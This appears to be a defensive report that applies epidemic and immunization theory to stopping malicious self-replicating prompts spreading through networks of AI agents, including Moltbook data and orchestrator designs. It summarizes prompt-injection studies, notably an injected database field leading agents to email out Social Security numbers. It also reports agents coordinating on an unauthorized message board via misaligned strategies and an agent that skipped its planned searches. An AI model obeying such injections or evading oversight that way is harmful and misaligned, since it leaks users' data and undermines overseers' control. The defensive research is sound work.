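A defender can do better by asking for a well-connected contact instead of a random one. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) tested this on networks of messages, guestbook entries and other interactions among roughly 10,000 members of an online community. Asking for a random contact with at least seven connections reduced the share of members that had to be immunized from about 26% to about 6%, close to the result of full targeting. Asking for a contact better connected than the person answering gave a result in between.

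However, always asking for the best-connected contact can fail because almost every node names the same few hubs. The defender then runs out of new nodes to protect while the rest of the network is still connected.

In *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Echenique and Moreno extend the defender's search beyond a node's immediate neighbors. For each node, the defender finds the best-connected node within a set distance and protects it, unless a protected node is already nearby. On maps of the Internet, this worked better than acquaintance immunization with the same number of protected nodes, but less well than full targeting. At most about half of the protected nodes on one map, and at most 70% on another, were nodes that full targeting would also protect.

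### Seeing part of the network

Sometimes a defender can count connections for only a few nodes at a time. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues, 2020) models this case. The defender sees *n* random nodes, protects the one with the most connections, and repeats with a new sample. This is random immunization when *n* = 1 and full targeting when *n* covers the whole network.

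On random graphs, where degrees vary only moderately, seeing about ten nodes at a time was almost as good as seeing everything. Let *u* be the share of nodes that can remain unprotected when the infection dies out. Liu and colleagues found that its shortfall from the full-knowledge value shrinks as

u(∞) − u(n) ~ (1/n)e^(−αn)

where α depends on the network. The exponential term means that each additional node in the sample soon adds very little.

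Scale-free networks require larger samples. For exponents γ between 2 and 3, *u* is proportional to N^(−(3−γ)/2n) when *n* is small. With a million nodes and γ = 2.5, this factor is 0.03 for *n* = 1 and 0.5 for *n* = 5. To keep *u* from falling towards zero as the network grows, *n* must grow roughly as the logarithm of *N*, which is about 14 for a million nodes.

A sample of ten nodes isn't enough in every network with hubs. In the earlier network of 9,900 nodes with four connections each and 100 hubs with 100 connections each, a sample of ten includes a hub only about one time in ten. The table gives rough numbers for ending an epidemic in that network at a spreading rate of 0.25, using the same degree-based threshold formula as before and assuming that connections are otherwise random.

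| What the defender sees | Which nodes the defender protects | Nodes to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Every node's degree | The hubs | 100 |
| One contact of each of 2,500 random picks | Those that at least two picks name | 280 |
| The degrees of 100 random nodes at a time | The best connected in each sample | 360 |
| One contact of each of 1,450 random picks | All those that a pick names | 1,200 |
| The degrees of ten random nodes at a time | The best connected in each sample | 2,300 |
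| Nothing | Random nodes | 8,300 |

Following connections is efficient here because the hubs are only 1% of the nodes but hold a fifth of all connection ends. However, the four methods that rely on partial knowledge each leave between four and eight hubs unprotected. If nodes can be reinfected, a single missed hub and its neighbours might keep the infection alive, as the calculation for the star showed. A defender worried about this would have to keep asking. With about 3,300 picks and the two-name rule, only about one hub would remain unfound, and the number of protected nodes would rise to about 400.

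A map with missing nodes poses a different problem. Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, generated networks of 1,000 people resembling a real network of people in Colorado Springs at risk of HIV and hepatitis C. They hid some people at random, used the remaining data to choose whom to immunize, and then simulated SIR outbreaks on the complete network.

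When few people were missing from the map, it worked best to immunize those with the highest degree or the highest betweenness, the share of shortest paths that run through a node. These methods became less effective as more people were missing. With 15% of people immunized by degree, the average outbreak reached 11% of the population when the map was complete and 42% when four-fifths of the people were missing. According to Lee and Jo's review, acquaintance methods become the most effective when about half the nodes are missing. In the original study, this threshold ranges from 40% to 80%, depending on how many people the defender can immunize. Random immunization was always the worst method, so even a very poor map was better than none.

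Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested a version of acquaintance immunization in which every newly named person joins the list for later picks. On the Colorado Springs networks, this version did as well as the same method with a complete list, or slightly better, because it tended to add well-connected people to the list and leave out the others. But it works only if people can identify contacts who are missing from the list and the defender can then immunize them. An operator may be able to identify agents that belong to another company, but usually can't immunize them.

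The best local method may also depend on how far an infection has already spread. *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (2026) found this for changing networks in which contagion passes through groups as well as pairs. The result could matter for agents in group chats.

### Inferring connections from infections

If nodes cannot list their contacts, a defender may still be able to infer the connections from the order in which nodes become infected. *Learn to Vaccinate* (Elahi, Mürmann and Thiran, 2025) presents a method for SIS epidemics that needs only a record of which nodes are infected in each round.

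For each node, the algorithm first lists every other node whose infection is often followed by that node's infection. This list includes false neighbours, since two unconnected nodes may tend to be infected at similar times because they share a contact. To test each candidate, the algorithm compares rounds in which every other candidate's state is the same from round to round. It removes the candidate if the candidate's own state makes too little difference to what happens next. Once it has a map, the algorithm looks for the set of nodes whose removal most reduces the largest eigenvalue Λ, which sets the 1/Λ threshold.

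Elahi and colleagues tested this method on 40-node networks, which they built by adding random connections to the transmission tree of a 2009 influenza outbreak in Beijing. They vaccinated seven nodes, and each vaccination cut the chance of infection per contact by 80%. After 100 rounds of observation, the method already did better than random vaccination, and it stopped improving at about 800 rounds. Choosing the nodes with the highest degree on the inferred map also worked well, though less well than minimizing the eigenvalue.

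This approach is too slow for a fast outbreak among agents. The prompt in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, so an operator who needed 100 rounds of data would have the map only long after the damage was done. The approach would better suit a persistent, low-level infection. An operator might also release a harmless self-replicating prompt in an isolated copy of the system and track its spread, but Elahi and colleagues did not study agents, and nobody seems to have tried this.

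### What to ask about agents

No study has tested acquaintance immunization on agents, so the idea that it would work on them is inferred from the network models. It would also be unnecessary in many systems, because an operator who built a team of one orchestrator and 20 workers knows which agent is the orchestrator. The method could help where agents belong to many owners or choose their own partners while running, so nobody has a complete map.

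Message logs are probably the best substitute for asking agents to name their contacts. An operator could pick an agent at random, select one of the agents it recently exchanged messages with, and harden that one. Selecting a random message instead would favour the partner the agent messages most. That may be an advantage if frequent messages give a payload more chances to spread, but it differs from the method Cohen and colleagues analysed. Logs of direct messages also miss contacts through shared files and memory stores. To include these, the log has to record who wrote each item and who opened it.

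Agent directories are less informative. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced to let agents from different providers work together, each provider publishes an "agent card" describing what its agent can do. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) lists a name, an address and basic capabilities as the usual contents of such simple descriptions. A directory of cards could therefore give a defender a list of agents to pick from at random, but not those agents' contacts. The list may also be incomplete. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), A2A defines no discovery mechanism, and an orchestrator may get a card's address from a registry, a standard web location or its own settings. The orchestrator also places the card's free text in its context window, and a language model that a defender used to read the cards would likewise be exposed to any injection in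 them.

Tool permissions show which agents could contact each other, including routes that no agent has used yet. An attacker could use those routes, so permissions are a good guide to the worst case. But if every agent has permission to message every other, they all have the same number of possible connections, and permissions are little help in finding the hubs.

A defender who has the text of the messages but no record of who received them might be able to infer the connections from the content. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two existing attacks that infer connections this way, using small teams of agents arranged in chains, trees and stars. The better attack compares the content of different agents' outputs, and it recovered the connections with an F1 score above 0.87. (F1 is 1 when the method finds every true connection and reports no false ones.) Cheung and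 colleagues treat this as a threat, since an attacker who knows the topology can target the central agents, but the same technique might help a defender find them.

### Which way the connection runs

Asking an agent to name a contact is ambiguous when messages travel one way, because the contact could be an agent it reads from or one that reads from it. Asking for an agent it reads from tends to find agents with many readers, because each reader can name them. Asking for an agent that reads from it tends to find agents that read from many others.

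On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post, replies mostly go one way. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined replies among about 6,000 agents during the site's first three and a half days. When one agent had replied to another, the other had replied back only about 20% of the time. The median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one, while a few agents replied to very many. A reply suggests that its writer had read the post, so a payload would travel from the post's author to the replier. Asking agents whom they have replied to would therefore lead to widely read authors, while asking who has replied to them would lead to the few very active repliers.

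Replies also show only part of what agents read, since an agent can read a post without answering. Holtz could see how many followers each agent had, but the site's programming interface did not provide the full list of who followed whom. An outside defender would face the same limit.

To contain a prompt, the defender wants to find agents that both read from many others and have many readers. Lee and Jo show that whether one question can find such agents depends on the correlation between in-degree and out-degree. If agents that read a lot also tend to have many readers, either version of the question works. If the two are unrelated, asking who reads an agent's output finds agents that read a lot but whose own output reaches no more agents than average, such as an agent that only writes a log.

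A reasonable rule would be to ask both questions and harden the agents named in answer to both. In the team of 21, the answer to both is the orchestrator, because every worker receives tasks from it and returns results to it. This rule resembles the two-name rule and would probably need more picks for the same reason, but no published test shows how many.

### When infected agents name false contacts

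Cohen and colleagues expected their method to be harder to manipulate than targeted immunization. People who want a vaccine may exaggerate how many contacts they have, but under acquaintance immunization their answers protect someone else. They also have a reason to answer honestly, since an infected contact could infect them. Gallos and colleagues also saw asking about a contact as a way to avoid selfish answers.

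Infection reverses this incentive. The payload spreads further if the agent's contacts remain unprotected, so an attacker could include an instruction to conceal them. The agent might refuse to answer, name an agent that does not exist, or name one with few connections so that the defender wastes protection on it. *ZeusMilker* (Karuppayah, Roos and colleagues, 2015) describes a precedent in computer malware, a network of infected computers that defenders mapped by asking each machine for its neighbours. The malware gave out only part of each list and blocked addresses that asked too often.

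By simple arithmetic, a few false answers should do limited harm. If five of the 20 workers are infected and never name the orchestrator, a question still leads to it 15 times in 21. In a larger network, if infected agents make up a share *x* of the picks and conceal every hub, the defender has to ask about 1/(1 − x) times as many questions. Each false answer can waste protection on at most one agent, and under the two-name rule it takes two false answers to waste it. The danger grows as the infection spreads, because late in an outbreak most of the agents that could identify a hub may be infected. This is a reason to choose which agents to harden before any attack.

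Cohen and colleagues also suggested adding some randomness by occasionally leaving a named contact unprotected and occasionally protecting the node that was picked. They argued that this would make manipulation less practical and improve privacy with little downside. Directly hardening a few of the picked agents would also protect some agents whose contacts never name them.

A more important safeguard is to identify each agent's contacts from the messaging software's log of every delivery instead of asking the agents. An infected agent cannot remove a real contact from that log. The log has to be outside the orchestrator's control, since a compromised orchestrator could otherwise falsify the records for the whole team.

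Even an accurate log can contain misleading connections, because an infected agent can send real messages to agents it would otherwise never contact. Cheung and colleagues ran the closest test of this, using false connections as a defense. Their software made agents send extra messages, chosen to leave the team's work largely unchanged, which reduced the F1 score of the better mapping attack from above 0.87 to 0.62. Filters based on similarity or on a language model's judgement did not reliably remove the extra messages.

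In that test, the attackers drew the map using only the text. A defender with delivery records would know which messages were sent but might not know which ones mattered. Counting each sender once, however many messages it sends, would limit how much a single infected agent could inflate another's apparent importance. The attacker would then need many infected agents to contact a quiet worker to make it look like a hub.

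## Do networks of AI agents have hubs?

Some networks of AI agents have hubs because a developer designed them that way, and in others hubs seem to form without being planned. In a team of agents built by one company, a developer decides which agents exchange messages, so any hub is known before the system runs. In an open population, agents with many different owners choose what to read and answer, so someone has to measure their interactions to find any hubs.

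### Teams with a layout chosen in advance

In a hub-and-spoke team, workers communicate only with the orchestrator. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator directs team leads, who direct the workers. A chain passes work from one agent to the next, a ring joins the two ends of a chain, and a mesh connects every agent to every other. The table compares these layouts for 21 agents with two-way connections. The last column gives the size of the largest group of agents still connected to each other after a defender makes the best-connected agent immune.

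| Layout | Average connections per agent | Connections of the best-connected agent | Largest group left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 1.9 | 20 | 1 |
| Hierarchy (4 leads with 4 workers each) | 1.9 | 5 | 16 |
| Chain | 1.9 | 2 | 10, if the defender picks the middle agent |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Mesh | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first three layouts have the same number of connections, but immunizing one agent affects them very differently. In the hierarchy, the orchestrator has four connections and each team lead has five, so a defender who goes by number of connections alone would immunize a lead and leave 16 agents connected. Immunizing the orchestrator instead splits the system into four teams of five. In a mesh, every agent has the same number of connections, so targeting offers no advantage.

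*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews several frameworks for building such teams. MetaGPT simulates a software company by writing standard operating procedures into its agents' prompts, so the workflow largely determines which agent reads whose output. Mixture-of-Agents stacks agents in layers and combines their intermediate outputs. AutoGen provides general infrastructure for conversations between agents, so the developer decides more of the layout.

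MacNet, another framework in the review, arranges agents in a directed acyclic graph, a network whose arrows never lead back to where they started. A payload can still spread forward, but it cannot return to an agent that has recovered, which rules out the reinfection that sustains an SIS epidemic around a hub. The payload can return, however, if the agents also share a memory store or if a second run reads files left by the first.

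Designed teams are also small. Li and colleagues report that most studies use fewer than 50 agents, because communication overhead tends to degrade step-by-step reasoning in larger groups.

### Moltbook, an open population

The best-measured open population of AI agents is on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for agents that launched in late January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months, written by 184,909 active agents, about 12% of registered accounts. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and have since fallen by more than 90%. Most studies of the network's structure cover the busy first weeks, so they may not describe the site as it is now.

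In these studies' graphs, an arrow usually points from each commenter to the author of the post or comment it answers. A payload in a post travels the other way, from author to commenter. An agent's in-degree, the number of agents that have commented on its content, is therefore a rough count of the agents it could infect. Its out-degree, the number of agents whose content it has commented on, is a rough count of the agents that could infect it.

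Connections on Moltbook are very unequal. Li and colleagues mapped 22,021 agents from data up to 4 February. Agents had 19 connections on average and a median of five, while the best-connected one had 16,879. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used a snapshot of 17,417 agents from 2 February. The 10% of agents that received the most attention drew nearly half of all incoming interactions. The number of others each agent commented on varied even more, because a few agents commented on exceptionally many. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) also found a few central hubs in a smaller sample collected after Meta had bought the site.

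The agents that receive the most comments are mostly not the ones that write the most. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,083 accounts from the first 12 days. The most popular author received comments from 423 agents, while the busiest commenter commented on posts by 3,473. The top 20 commenters and the top 20 recipients of comments had no account in common.

The case for protecting hubs may hold despite this split. On a one-way network, the epidemic threshold depends on the average product of in-degree and out-degree, and a few agents that are high on both can dominate that average. This can happen even if the two are only weakly correlated across all agents, as Li and colleagues found (0.21).

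Li and colleagues list how many agents commented on the content of each of the ten agents they rank as most influential, and how many agents each of the ten commented on. These counts allow a rough calculation. If the two counts were unrelated, their product would average about 90 across all 22,021 agents. The ten listed agents alone bring that average to at least 174. One of them, eudaemon_0, contributes 134 of this, since it received comments from 1,244 agents and commented on content by 2,368. By this estimate, the ten agents cut the epidemic threshold almost in half. The agents that matter most for contagion are therefore the rare ones that both receive comments from many agents and comment on many others. A list of the most popular authors would include several that comment on hardly anyone. For example, SelfOrigin, seventh in the ranking, received comments from 752 agents but commented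 on only two.

Moltbook's hubs connect mainly to agents with few connections. The correlation between the degrees of connected agents was −0.21 in Holtz's data from the first three and a half days and −0.19 in Li and colleagues' data. Hou and Ji found that the correlation was more negative than in randomly rewired networks with the same degrees, so unequal degrees alone do not explain it. In Hu and Tang's simulations, this pattern of connections favours the defender.

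### Hubs as bridges

A hub can be measured by its number of connections (degree) or by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other agents (betweenness). *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 agents over 30 days, from 28 January to 26 February. The top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of all engagement. In the graph of direct connections between agents, the top 1% by degree held about 12% of the connections, but the top 1% by betweenness held about 46% of all betweenness, so a small group of agents lies on a large share of the shortest paths.

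The 46% needs some care because its graph connects agents that took part in the same burst of activity, rather than agents that replied to each other. By default, a burst is at least five agents acting on one post or comment within ten minutes. An agent with high betweenness in this graph links groups of agents that react together, so it could plausibly carry a payload between them, but nobody has shown that text passes between those groups through it.

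The site's own management may also have helped make some agents hubs. In MoltGraph, 2,328 agents, almost a fifth of the total, are linked to the X account of Moltbook's creator, who made many agents for maintenance and testing, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion are all linked to that account. Moltbook is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that hubs form without anyone planning them. This could help defenders, since one owner might be able to harden many hubs at once.

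### What happens when the hubs are removed

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, came closest to testing immunization on a real agent network. They built a graph of almost 40,000 agents from 1.5 million comments, removed some of the agents, and measured how much of the original network stayed in one connected piece.

| Agents removed | Random agents | Agents with comments from the most others | Agents that commented on the most others |
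|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

When Sodano and colleagues removed agents at random, few of the remaining agents were cut off. Removing the 1% that commented on the most other agents, about 400 agents, cut off roughly another quarter of the network. Removing the 1% that received comments from the most agents had almost no effect at first. A likely reason is that many little-noticed agents are connected to the rest only because a prolific commenter once answered them, while agents that comment on a popular author usually have other connections.

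Sodano and colleagues ignored the direction of the arrows in this experiment. A real payload has to follow the arrows and will sometimes fail to spread, so the connected piece is an upper limit on what it could reach. On Moltbook, almost every agent belongs to the connected piece when direction is ignored, but only 33.5% belong to the largest group in which each agent can reach every other by following the arrows. A payload that survives by reinfecting agents would have to do so mostly inside that group.

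Even with this caveat, the experiment supports the theory's central claim. Targeting works much better than random choice on a network of real agents, provided the defender counts the right kind of connection. But removing the best 5% of targets left more than half of the network connected, so a payload that nearly always succeeds could still spread widely.

### A heavy tail is enough

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived their most striking results for scale-free networks, and Moltbook is not strictly scale-free. Sodano and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of agents commenting on each agent and got an exponent of 1.53, but at the worst point the fitted curve missed the data by about 19 percentage points. In MoltGraph, the fitted exponents run from 1.95 to 2.83, depending on how the graph is drawn, and the data fail the standard test for a pure power law in every version. De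 Marzo and colleagues examined comments per post, which measures attention rather than an agent's connections. The tail of that distribution was consistent with a power law during the launch, but a lognormal distribution fitted better over the whole eight months. A lognormal also has a long tail, but it eventually falls off faster than a power law.

This difference matters little to a defender. A true power law is needed only for the claim that the epidemic threshold falls towards zero as a network grows without limit. On a network of fixed size, targeting works because a few nodes contribute most of the average squared degree ⟨k²⟩. The earlier example with 100 equal hubs was far from a power law, yet immunizing those hubs ended the epidemic.

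In Sodano and colleagues' data, agents received comments from an average of 14.4 others, with a median of six. The same check works for a hypothetical network with two-way connections whose degrees follow a lognormal distribution with that average and median. Its epidemic threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, is about 0.012. If every node had the average degree, the threshold would be 0.069, almost six times as high. The best-connected 1% of nodes have about 16% of the connection ends but contribute 63% of ⟨k²⟩. Immunizing them raises the threshold to about 0.032, or 2.7 times its original value, while immunizing a random 1% raises it by 1%.

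The useful facts about an agent network are how much of ⟨k²⟩ comes from its few most connected agents and whether a defender can find them. Whether the tail of the degree distribution passes a statistical test for a power law matters only for extrapolating to much larger networks.

### Reading leaves no public trace

All of these graphs leave out agents that read a post without commenting, and there are probably many of them. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded posts from 175,886 agents over 78 days, but its comment graph contains only 18,881. Some of the missing agents may have had no contact with anyone. Others read without commenting, and some commented but were missed because the archive has comments for fewer than a quarter of the posts listed as having any. The most-discussed post in MoltGraph had 895 different commenters in a forum with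 about 115,000 subscribers. If even one subscriber in twenty read the post, the commenters would be less than a sixth of its readers.

Missing data also distort the ranking of hubs. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so they undercounted the connections of the authors whose posts drew the most attention. They could see how many votes a post received but not who cast them, and the voters' identities might have revealed some of the agents that read without commenting. Gautam and colleagues withheld the list of who follows whom because it might indicate which people run which groups of agents. That list might not identify the hubs anyway, because De Marzo and colleagues note that agents on Moltbook find posts by browsing forums and ranked feeds, not through social ties. An agent's number of posts is also a poor measure of its audience, since Ting and colleagues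 found that it correlated only weakly (0.25) with the agent's number of followers.

The graphs can also err by including hubs that a prompt cannot infect. Gautam and colleagues found that the same account had posted 18.5% of the comments in their archive word for word more than once. An account that pastes one comment under every post may be a simple script with no language model behind it. It would rank among the busiest commenters, but hardening it would protect nobody. The busiest account in Sodano and colleagues' data wrote almost 121,000 comments, about 8% of the total. Before hardening such an account, a defender should check that it reads the posts and comments it replies to.

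If a busy commenter does run on a language model, it may be more dangerous than the one-way picture suggests. An infected agent that comments on thousands of posts leaves a copy of the payload under each one, where the author and later visitors may read it. The network then also needs an arrow from commenter to author, and how often a payload would spread in that direction depends on how many agents read the comments on their own posts. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, but an agent can read a comment without replying, so this figure doesn't show how many were read.

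A platform's operator can track agents' exposure to posts better than outside researchers can. Agents reach Moltbook through its API, so the servers could log which agent requested which posts. The log would include posts that an agent downloaded but ignored, but it would show what each agent could have read rather than which agents talked to each other. No published study of Moltbook uses such a log.

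### Hubs that are not agents

Exposure maps would probably also show that many of the largest hubs are places, such as group chats, rather than agents. The earlier group chat of 30 agents had no hub because only agents counted as nodes. If the chat also counts as a node, 60 arrows replace the 870, one in each direction between each agent and the chat, and the chat becomes a hub with 30 connections each way. The mesh in the table of layouts likewise becomes a hub-and-spoke network if all its messages pass through one channel and that channel counts as a node.

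A shared memory store, a code repository and a registry of add-on skills can all act as hubs. After an infected agent writes the payload to one of them, every agent that reads the entry is exposed to it, even if the infected agent is no longer active. The web page that AgentWorm's links pointed to was a hub of this kind.

On Moltbook, the largest such hub is a forum called "general", which holds 60% of the posts in Gautam and colleagues' archive. Price and colleagues connected every two agents that had posted in the same forum. This gave 10,191 agents about 32 million connections out of a possible 52 million, and most of those connections came from "general". When they left out every forum with more than 100 members, the remaining network had only 804 agents, split into 99 communities. Two agents that post in the same forum may never read each other, so these figures exaggerate the contact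 between agents. But in the Moltbook studies, removing individual agents never came close to breaking up a network as thoroughly as leaving out the large forums did.

The ranked feed is another hub, and attackers may be able to influence it. In MoltGraph, posts with a burst of activity from several agents later appeared in the feed 243% more often than similar posts without one, or 105% more often after Mukherjee and colleagues excluded accounts tied to the site's maintenance. Some of these posts may have been more interesting, which would explain both the burst and the ranking. Still, a few cooperating accounts might put a payload in front of many readers, even if none of those accounts is a hub.

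### What protecting a shared channel involves

A forum or memory store has no model to train or manipulate, so protecting it means controlling what agents can write there, how long the text stays and who can read it. An operator can screen each entry before other agents see it, restrict writing to a few agents, or record the author of every entry in order to find all the text from an infected agent during a cleanup.

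Screening messages at the channel takes much less computation than screening them at every reader. In the chat with 30 agents, a filter on the channel inspects each message once, while separate filters on the readers inspect it 29 times in total. If every filter misses 3% of payloads and the readers' filters are independent, a payload has a 59% chance of getting past at least one of them, compared with 3% for the channel's filter. The average number of readers exposed is the same in both cases, slightly under one, because a failure of the channel's filter exposes all 29 readers at once. Filters on individual readers are also rarely independent. If they all run the same model, a payload that gets past one will probably get past the rest, so 29 inspections give nearly the same protection as one.

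Screening has to happen before other agents see the text. Holtz found that the median time from a post to its first comment was 24 seconds. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. A moderator who deletes a payload after several hours has therefore probably missed the period when most agents read it. Deleting the post also doesn't remove copies that agents have already saved elsewhere, such as those in the configuration files of AgentWorm's victims.

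Protecting a registry of add-ons would start with reviewing each add-on and having its publisher sign it digitally. The most-discussed post in MoltGraph was a warning that compared the instruction files in add-on skills to unsigned programs. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. A publisher whose own agent is infected could sign a payload without noticing.

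## Does protecting the orchestrator stop a malicious prompt from spreading?

Protecting the orchestrator stops a malicious prompt from spreading only if the prompt has no other route to the workers and the protected orchestrator neither obeys it nor passes it on. Tests with language-model agents suggest that real systems often fail at least one of these conditions.

### One orchestrator and 20 workers

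Consider again the team of one orchestrator and 20 workers that never contact each other. One worker is infected, and each contact between an infected agent and a healthy one transmits the payload with probability 0.5. The infected worker therefore infects the orchestrator half the time, and an infected orchestrator infects each of the other 19 workers half the time. The average number of infected workers, including the first, is

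1 + 0.5 × 19 × 0.5 = 5.75

This average combines two very different outcomes. Half the time, the orchestrator isn't infected and the infection stops at the first worker. The other half, the orchestrator is infected, along with an average of 10.5 workers.

If the orchestrator is immune, the infection never spreads beyond the first worker. If the defender instead protects one of the 20 healthy agents at random, there is a 1 in 20 chance of picking the orchestrator. Picking a worker only lowers the average number of infected workers to 5.5, so random protection leaves 5.275 on average. Even protecting ten workers would leave an average of 3.25 infected.

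The next case adds a file that every worker reads. An infected worker writes the payload into the file with probability 0.5, and each worker that reads the infected file becomes infected with probability 0.5. The file now spreads the payload between workers as the orchestrator did before, so the average is again 5.75 even though the orchestrator is immune.

| Ways to spread | Protected | Infected workers on average |
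|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | Nothing | 5.75 |
| Orchestrator only | One random agent | 5.275 |
| Orchestrator only | Orchestrator | 1 |
| Orchestrator and file | Nothing | 11.7 |
| Orchestrator and file | Orchestrator | 5.75 |
| Orchestrator and file | Orchestrator and file | 1 |

Protecting the orchestrator still halves the outbreak in the team with a file. But a defender who overlooked the file would expect one infected worker and end up with almost six.

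### Routes that bypass the orchestrator

Shared stores can also be hubs, and an operator may not know that one exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for routes between agents in 14 deployments of public software for testing agents, where each agent should work alone. One program, mini-SWE-agent, ran its agents in separate containers (sealed-off software environments) but left the containers on a common network. Wu and colleagues started a small server in one container and read three freshly generated markers from it in another. Switching off the second container's network closed the route. No language model took part, so the test shows that a payload could travel this way, but not that an agent would find the route.

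Agents have found shared channels in practice. Wu and colleagues recount an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. The research organizations METR and Redwood investigated and counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies on difficult tasks, so this was not a case of a malicious prompt spreading. But a malicious prompt posted on such a board could reach its readers without passing through any orchestrator.

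According to the survey *SoK* (2026), a defence must do more than protect one agent if the same effect can arrive by another route. A defender can therefore protect channels as well as agents, and *MESA* (2026) ranks channels for this purpose.

### A resistant orchestrator with weak workers

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a hardened orchestrator can protect the other agents in its system. The orchestrator passes tasks to a database agent, which looks up information about employees, and a notification agent, which sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has permission to see it.

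The attacker has no such permission, but can place an injection in the department name field of the public table. Later, a user with permission asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the injection, fetches the Social Security numbers and tells the orchestrator to have them sent to the attacker's address. The orchestrator passes this request to the notification agent, which sends the email.

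Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, combining ten attacks in two versions with five user questions and three database sizes. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the attacker needed an average of 4 to 9 user questions for one successful theft, depending on the attack version and database size. The attacker needed 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1. o4-mini leaked the numbers in only one of the six settings, about once in 500 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them.

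They then mixed the most resistant model with the weakest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, a theft took 6 to 16 questions, so the resistant orchestrator gave little more protection than a weak one. The weak database agent had paraphrased the injection in a way that hid its purpose, so the request that reached the orchestrator contained no direct sign of an attack. With the models swapped, a theft took at least 84 questions, and in most settings the attack never worked.

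This result does not contradict the calculation for 21 agents, which starts with one worker already infected, whereas in OMNI-LEAK the attack enters through the database agent, and hardening that agent can prevent the first infection. But the result undermines the assumption that a model that resists an attack in its original wording will also resist it after another agent rewords it.

Resistance also depended on what the attacker asked for. In a version without the notification agent, the attacker used the injection to ask the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once in 78 to 500 questions, depending on the database size. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it wary specifically of suspicious email addresses. A self-replicating prompt also spreads by getting an agent to copy text to a place where others will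 read it, so a test based only on emails could overstate a model's resistance to contagion.

The attack compromised several agents in turn, but the prompt did not copy itself. Each agent received a different instruction, and none had to pass on the original text. The paraphrasing that helped this attack might have broken a prompt that must be copied exactly to spread.

### Orchestrators that accept one worker's answer

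An orchestrator can also fail by trusting a worker too much, even when it has evidence that the worker is wrong. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as orchestrators in three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and carry their messages. In each task, three workers served the user and a fourth had a harmful goal or ignored a danger. In one example, the user wants to free disk space and the installed cleaning tool deletes every cache directory.

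When another worker contradicted the risky worker's response, the orchestrator still acted on that response 72% of the time on average across 16 combinations of model and harness, and the lowest rate was 48%. Consulting more workers helped only partly. When the orchestrator had consulted all four workers and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25%.

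Each worker came with a description that could show whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. When Mao and colleagues reversed these descriptions, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 26% to 75%. An attacker who can change a worker's description may therefore not need to change its model.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a system of ten agents. The orchestrator routed tasks to a planner, two researchers, an analyst and a coder, and four more agents reviewed and assembled the result. One attack used false plans and fake reviewer approvals to try to make the orchestrator commit to an answer without checking it. This worked in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on which model the agents ran (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5).

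The problem also occurs without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues examined 147 records of ordinary agent runs and found unchecked acceptance of this kind in 78 of them. In one, the agent planned four searches, carried out none and gave its final answer at the second step.

Neither study used a self-replicating prompt. In the first, a worker misled the orchestrator with bad advice. In the second, malicious content spread because agents used one another's output, not because it contained instructions to copy it. Both studies therefore measure how easily a worker can influence an orchestrator, which is only part of what a self-replicating prompt needs to spread.

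### A single point of failure

A compromised orchestrator can do more damage than a compromised worker, which is a reason to protect it even where doing so would not stop contagion. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in debates among agents. Five agents proposed answers, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers once. An orchestrator assigned the task and wrote the final answer. All the agents ran GPT-4o except in tests that compared models.

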